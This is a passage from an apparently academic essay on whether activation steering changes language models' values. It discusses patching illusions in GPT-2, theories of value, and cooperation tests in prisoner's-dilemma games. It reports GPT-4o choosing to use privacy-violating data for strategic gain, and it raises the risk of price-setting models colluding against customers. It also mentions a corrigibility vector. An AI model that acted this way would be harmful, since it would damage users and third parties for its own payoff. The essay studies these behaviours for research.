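Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, stores it as (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second stored number plus the third, so the output is always x. The first number has no effect on the output, the second could affect it but is always zero, and the third determines it.

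Suppose the input is 1, and we patch in the value from a run with input 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The first number differs by 4 between the runs, and the patch splits this difference between the first two numbers. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The patch has this effect by raising the second number from 0 to 2, while the third number, which normally carries the signal, stays at 1. Judging by the output alone, we would seem to have found where the network stores its input.

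Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to finish a sentence in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They searched a feed-forward layer and the residual stream for directions that made the model favour the wrong name. They then removed the part of the feed-forward direction that could not affect the answer, and the part of the residual-stream direction that the three most important attention heads could not read. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

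| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

If the feed-forward layer normally carried this information, replacing its whole state should have worked at least as well as replacing one direction, but it had a slight opposite effect. The residual stream passed both tests. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching it is less likely to mislead, because everything the earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through it.

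Most steering experiments also act on the residual stream, and averaging offers some further protection. In the simple network, an average difference between runs would leave out the second number because it is always zero. A vector trained to produce a desired output would probably use that number, because it has twice the third number's effect on the output. Trained vectors often steer best, but they may therefore be weaker evidence than averaged vectors of how a model normally chooses. Very strong steering weakens the evidence in a similar way, even with averaged vectors, because it can put later layers into states that ordinary text never produces.

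Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The feed-forward patch changed GPT-2's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components often share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

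Wu and colleagues also applied the removal test to the third number in the simple network, which does carry the signal. Only 20% of the patch's effect remained when the shortened direction was left at its reduced length, so the test would wrongly reject the third number. Rescaling the direction to length one restores the full effect, but it also does this for the misleading direction. The test therefore cannot identify the genuine pathway in this network at either length. The results for GPT-2 are more convincing because replacing the whole state gave a second test.

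If steering works through a pathway that is normally inactive, it does not show which values guided the model before, though this may not matter to a developer who only wants honest answers. Removing a direction from an unsteered model gives better evidence of what guides it, because if the behaviour weakens, the model was probably using that direction. Shi's framing vector did poorly on this test, since adding it changed moral verdicts considerably while removing it had almost no selective effect.

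### Values as stable patterns of choice

Whether step 4 follows also depends on what it takes to have a value. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines theories of belief and desire in order of how much internal structure they require. It concludes that almost all of them allow language agents, which are systems built around a language model to plan and act, to have beliefs and desires.

The least demanding theories define desires as dispositions, mainly dispositions to act. On these theories, a model values another player's welfare if it reliably makes choices that promote that welfare. Some versions also require a disposition to have conscious experiences, and steering experiments provide no evidence about whether a model has one.

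To satisfy the behavioural version, a steered model's choices should fit one value across many situations. Suppose a vector makes a model cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. This might show moderate concern for the partner, such as a weight of w = 0.5, or a disposition to reciprocate. The games in two earlier experiments give different evidence about this, if the model knows its partner's move and considers one round at a time:

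| Game | Partner's move | Player with w = 0.5 | Player who reciprocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues' prison sentences | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's points | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

The two players behave the same way in the first game and in opposite ways in the second. A researcher who used only the first game could find a stable pattern of behaviour without knowing which value it expressed.

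Even unsteered models often lack a stable pattern of choices. *Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and finds that models are not yet fully coherent. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected moral judgements, and that earlier conclusions about models' moral preferences did not hold up. Steering may therefore have to create a consistent pattern, not just shift one. To show that steering had done this, researchers would need to report whether the model's choices became more consistent as well as whether they became more cooperative.

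### Values as internal states

Other philosophers hold that to value something is to have an internal state that produces such choices, and that the choices are only its effects. On this view, two agents could make the same choices even though only one of them had the value. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore examine internal representations and dispositions to act separately when they ask whether ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions.

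Steering is especially relevant to this account because it changes an internal state directly. Four results together would make a good case:

- The state varies with the model's choices when nobody is steering it.
- Adding a normal amount of it changes those choices.
- Removing it weakens them.
- It works as a goal, so the model changes its move when the prompt says that a different move would help the other player.

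Zhang and colleagues' experiments on gifts came close to the first three results. The fourth is missing because the experiments did not rule out that the features just made particular numbers more likely.

### Values as responsiveness to reasons

A third account requires a model to choose as it does because of the relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues defended a similar standard for moral competence in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, explains that moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

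The researchers propose varying the details of a case, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They also recommend using new cases that models cannot have memorised, and presenting the same case in several wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. A model steered with an honesty vector would do well on these tests if it admitted its mistakes but still kept the party secret.

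The same idea gives a precise test for cooperation. Let B be the benefit that the partner gets if the model cooperates, and suppose the gap between the scores for cooperating and defecting is

d = a + bB

Here a is a general tendency to cooperate, and b is how strongly the model responds to the partner's benefit. Suppose a = −2 and b = 0.25 without steering. One vector raises a to −1, and another raises b to 0.5. The probabilities of cooperating are then:

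| Partner's benefit, B | Unsteered | Higher a | Higher b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

In an experiment with B fixed at 4, the two vectors would look equally successful. But the first also makes the model cooperate more when cooperating helps nobody, while the second changes its choices only when cooperating brings a benefit. A fixed vector could have the second effect because later layers combine it with information from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' dictator games with multipliers are the nearest existing test, but both vectors in the table would raise gifts in each version, as theirs did.

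A model also has to notice the relevant considerations. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov and colleagues, argues that most tests make this much easier by presenting a scenario that already picks out what matters. It adds that predicting people's moral judgements is not the same as reasoning well, just as perfectly predicting their answers to mathematical questions would not show competence in mathematics.

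According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, Kilov and colleagues found that models generally outperformed non-expert people on standard scenarios, with GPT-4o scoring significantly higher on four of five measures. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at identifying those features. Most steering experiments on games use short prompts that contain little except the payoffs, so they do not test whether a model can pick out relevant features from irrelevant details.

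This standard for having a value may be too strict, since people can care about fairness and still be slow to notice unfair treatment. But someone who relies on a steered model in unfamiliar situations has good reason to want the model to meet it.

### Judging well and acting well

A model may recognise the right action and still not take it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) studied nine unsteered models in repeated games where the ethical choice earned less. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each with a neutral version and three moral settings: business partners had promised to report their earnings truthfully, rival companies could violate users' privacy, or manufacturers could save money by polluting. The opponent always cooperated or always defected, and in some games the model was eliminated if its earnings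 fell too low. The prompts did not give the models explicit goals.

The table shows six of the nine models. Cooperation is the share of cooperative moves or, in the public goods game, the average share contributed. Payoff runs from 0% for the worst available result to 100% for the best.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral setting | Payoff, moral setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
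| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

The moral setting made every model more cooperative, but none always chose the ethical option. In one response that Backmann and colleagues print, GPT-4o decided to use privacy-violating data because this could be "strategically advantageous". Acting ethically was also risky. In rounds where a wrong move could eliminate the model, GPT-4o survived every time in the neutral version but only 53.9% of the time in the moral settings. The low payoffs of the more cooperative models follow from their cooperation, because defection always earns more against an opponent whose behaviour is fixed.

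GPT-4o judged standard moral scenarios better than non-experts did, yet it took the selfish option in nearly a third of its moves here. This suggests a gap between judgement and action, but the two results come from different cases, and Backmann and colleagues did not ask the models whether violating privacy was wrong. A direct test would have the same model judge a case and then play it, with and without steering. A vector that improved only the judgements would satisfy none of the three accounts, because each requires the value to affect what the model does.

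The models in these games also play only for imaginary rewards, such as points or dollars described in a prompt. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites a study by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which people's personalities predicted their choices in the prisoner's dilemma only when they stood to win real money. The models' choices may therefore resemble people's answers to hypothetical questions, which are a poorer guide to what those people would do with something at stake.

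### Temporary changes and endorsement

One reason to deny that steering changes values is that its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. But a fixed vector can become a permanent part of the model. Suppose a layer adds Wx + b to the residual stream, where x is an internal input, W a matrix of weights and b a fixed list of numbers called a bias. Replacing b with b + αv gives

h + Wx + (b + αv) = (h + Wx + b) + αv

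If steering adds the same vector at every position in a layer, changing that layer's bias can produce the same effect. The edited model would behave identically with nobody intervening, so whether the change is temporary depends on how the researcher implements it. Methods that adjust the intervention to the model's current state, such as Herbster and colleagues' reflection, would need more than a new bias.

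Making a change permanent does not make it deeper, however. Makelov and colleagues showed that patches along a single direction correspond to small edits of the model's weights. Researchers use similar edits to change the facts a model gives, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These edits can work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, and they often fail to change related facts as they should. A cooperation vector added permanently to the model's bias could likewise increase cooperation without changing related behaviour.

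A second objection is that the model never agreed to the change, but developers don't ask for a model's agreement when they train it either, so the lack of agreement cannot show that training gives a model values and steering does not. A better objection is that the new behaviour may not fit the rest of the model. Sun and Zhang found mismatches between the model's stated reasons and its choices at high steering strengths, which suggests that the new behaviour sometimes doesn't fit.

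Asking the steered model whether it endorses its new behaviour would not establish that the behaviour fits its values, because the vector may also change the answer. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector, for example, made a model more likely to consent to changes in itself. Researchers could instead show the unsteered model a record of the steered choices and ask it to assess them. Its approval would be modest evidence that the choices fit its values, since models' descriptions of themselves often fail to predict what they do.

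### When cooperation is the wrong target

More cooperation can also make a model worse by leaving it open to exploitation. When Ong and colleagues added agreeableness to a model, it cooperated in 44% of its moves against an opponent that always defected. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* reports a similar concern from experiments by Sakai and colleagues, who used personality prompts to make GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 more agreeable. All three could be led to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Conversely, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that a model steered towards self-interest may exploit others in negotiations and auctions.

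Cooperation between players can also harm people outside the game. Sun and Zhang mention the worry that language models that set prices will learn to collude. Suppose two sellers can each keep prices high (cooperate) or cut them (defect), with the usual payoffs. Together they earn 6 points if both keep prices high and 2 if both cut them. But if customers lose 6 points when prices are high, their loss exceeds the sellers' gain of 4, and the whole group is 2 points worse off. A seller who cares only about the other seller would favour high prices, while one who counts everyone equally would favour low ones.

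Researchers who claim that steering improved a model's values need to say which value. Concern for the other player, fairness, reciprocity and concern for everyone affected can all raise cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but they should lead to different behaviour towards a persistent defector or towards another seller who could help fix prices. A vector for concern for everyone should make a model more cooperative in the ordinary game and less willing to fix prices. If it made the model more willing to do both, the researchers would have strengthened some other value, or only a habit of cooperating.
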